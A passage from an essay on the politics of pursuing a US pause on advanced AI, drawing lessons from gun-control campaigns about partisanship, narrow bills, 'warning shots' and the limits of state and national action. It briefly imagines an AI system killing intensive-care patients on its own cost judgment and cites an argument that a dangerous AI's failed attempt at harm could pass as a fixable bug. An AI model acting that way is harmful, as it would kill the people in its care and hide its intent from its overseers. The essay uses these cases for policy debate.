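A party is more useful to people trying to block a law than to people trying to pass one. Gun-rights supporters can rely on 41 Republican senators, but since Sandy Hook, gun-control supporters have never had 60 Democratic ones. Pause supporters want Congress to act, which puts them in the weaker position. They could still use partisan energy to stop a federal law that overrode state AI rules. Leicht recalls that a loose coalition, whose members ranged from artists in Nashville to people on the right who feared AI disaster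 and agreed on very little else, defeated earlier attempts to block state regulation.

A campaign could also try to be bipartisan and fail, since it does not control politicians. If Trump keeps describing warnings about AI as a hoax, Republicans may come to associate a pause with Democrats, however carefully its supporters behave. Even then, supporters might prevent a complete party split by keeping a few Republicans involved, as Manchin-Toomey's sponsors did.

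### Asking for less

The gun laws Congress passed in 1993 and 2022 put no new duty on ordinary owners who sold a gun. A pause campaign could likewise start with safety tests, limits on AI systems that help build their successors, or a waiting period like Amodei's. Independent safety standards are far more popular in polls than a pause.

Legislators have already passed some narrower AI laws. In September 2026, the lawmakers who led the writing of what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws urged companies to slow down together, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They evidently still wanted more after those laws passed.

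But a modest AI bill may still meet strong opposition. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to have safety plans and outside audits. Leading companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores after he wrote a law much weaker than a pause. Negotiators on gun bills could reduce opposition by leaving out rules that affected ordinary owners. An AI safety rule already affects few voters directly, so narrowing it further would mainly appease companies.

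A narrow law could also leave out the part that matters most. The Brady bill's sponsors gave up checks on private sales in 1988, and Congress has not required them for most such sales in the decades since. People who think AI could escape human control within a few years can't wait that long. People mainly worried about fraud or unsafe products have much more to gain from a partial law. Whether to pursue one therefore depends on which harms a campaigner considers most urgent and how soon they might arrive.

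Supporters might avoid the Brady Act's problem by putting the next step into the first law. For example, Congress could require tests now and order a temporary halt if a system failed them. Opponents would attack that clause as a hidden pause, as gun-rights supporters attacked Manchin-Toomey as a step toward a registry. But the law would state when stricter limits would apply, and supporters would not have to return to Congress after the first failed test.

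### Preparing for a shocking event

Many people who worry about AI expect politicians to act after a "warning shot," a smaller disaster that alerts everyone before a larger one. Elmore argues against waiting for one, because an event will work as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next.

She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care after deciding their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals might first blame a power outage or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have stopped following the story or accepted another explanation. Mass shootings are much easier to understand, since everyone knows within hours that a gunman killed people, yet Congress still rejected most of the gun bills that followed.

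A near miss can also reassure people. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes Gwern, a writer on AI, who argues that a dangerous system's failed attempt to cause harm will often look like a harmless mistake that engineers can fix.

Within a week of the Hugging Face incident, employees published their statement, and within two months the heads of leading companies had endorsed a slowdown. The incident probably contributed to both, though employees and executives had other reasons for concern. It did not produce a federal pause. Similarly, a shooting often starts negotiations over gun laws without determining the outcome.

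*Warning shots*, an essay written after the incident, argues that governments may not need a disaster to act, because politicians could die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else and so have a personal reason to prevent one. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one. But recognizing the danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building thousands of these weapons.

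*Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives another reason not to wait. It predicts that any clear AI disaster would come from a system much weaker than superintelligence. Congress might then regulate the kind of system that had failed and leave the more dangerous kind alone. Congress tailored the 2022 gun law to recent events in this way, concentrating on buyers under 21 after two 18-year-olds had committed massacres.

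The lesson for supporters is to prepare a bill and find sponsors in both parties before a disaster happens. The Senate passed the 2022 gun law within a month of the Uvalde shooting, and voters' concern about guns fell sharply over the summer. Preparation costs little compared with a national campaign, and much of the work would be useful even without a disaster. But it can't ensure that Congress chooses the prepared bill, and a disaster large enough to change many votes might also be too large to recover from.

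### The limits of state action

After losing in Congress, gun-control groups could turn to the states, and Colorado, Virginia and Minnesota now require background checks that Congress has rejected. A check in Colorado can stop a prohibited buyer there even if the neighboring state does nothing, although some buyers will cross the border. But if Colorado banned the development of more powerful AI, a company could train its next system in Texas, and Coloradans would face much the same risks as before.

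States can still require companies to publish safety plans, report accidents or accept outside tests. Their laws might also give legislators elsewhere a model. But Sanders and Schneier describe a December 2025 order in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold money from them. Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state AI laws, much as the NRA wanted the Brady compromise to override stricter state gun laws.

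A national pause would also have the problem of companies moving elsewhere. The employees' statement, as thezvi reproduces it, says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* argues that the United States should maximize its lead over China. A senator who accepts that argument could oppose a pause even if most voters in her state wanted one and many would punish her for voting no.

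Some advocates think this makes people too pessimistic about regulation. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter-productive* points out that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI. Those laws show that governments are willing to regulate AI, but regulating its use is much easier than agreeing to stop its development. For the United States to join a pause by formal treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it, a higher threshold than the one that stopped Manchin-Toomey.

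Opponents of background checks argued that criminals would ignore the law. Opponents of a pause can make the same argument about foreign governments, and theirs is stronger because one country that kept going could put everyone else at risk. Supporters would need a reliable way to check whether other countries had stopped. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to help develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, which it could do without Congress first agreeing to a pause.
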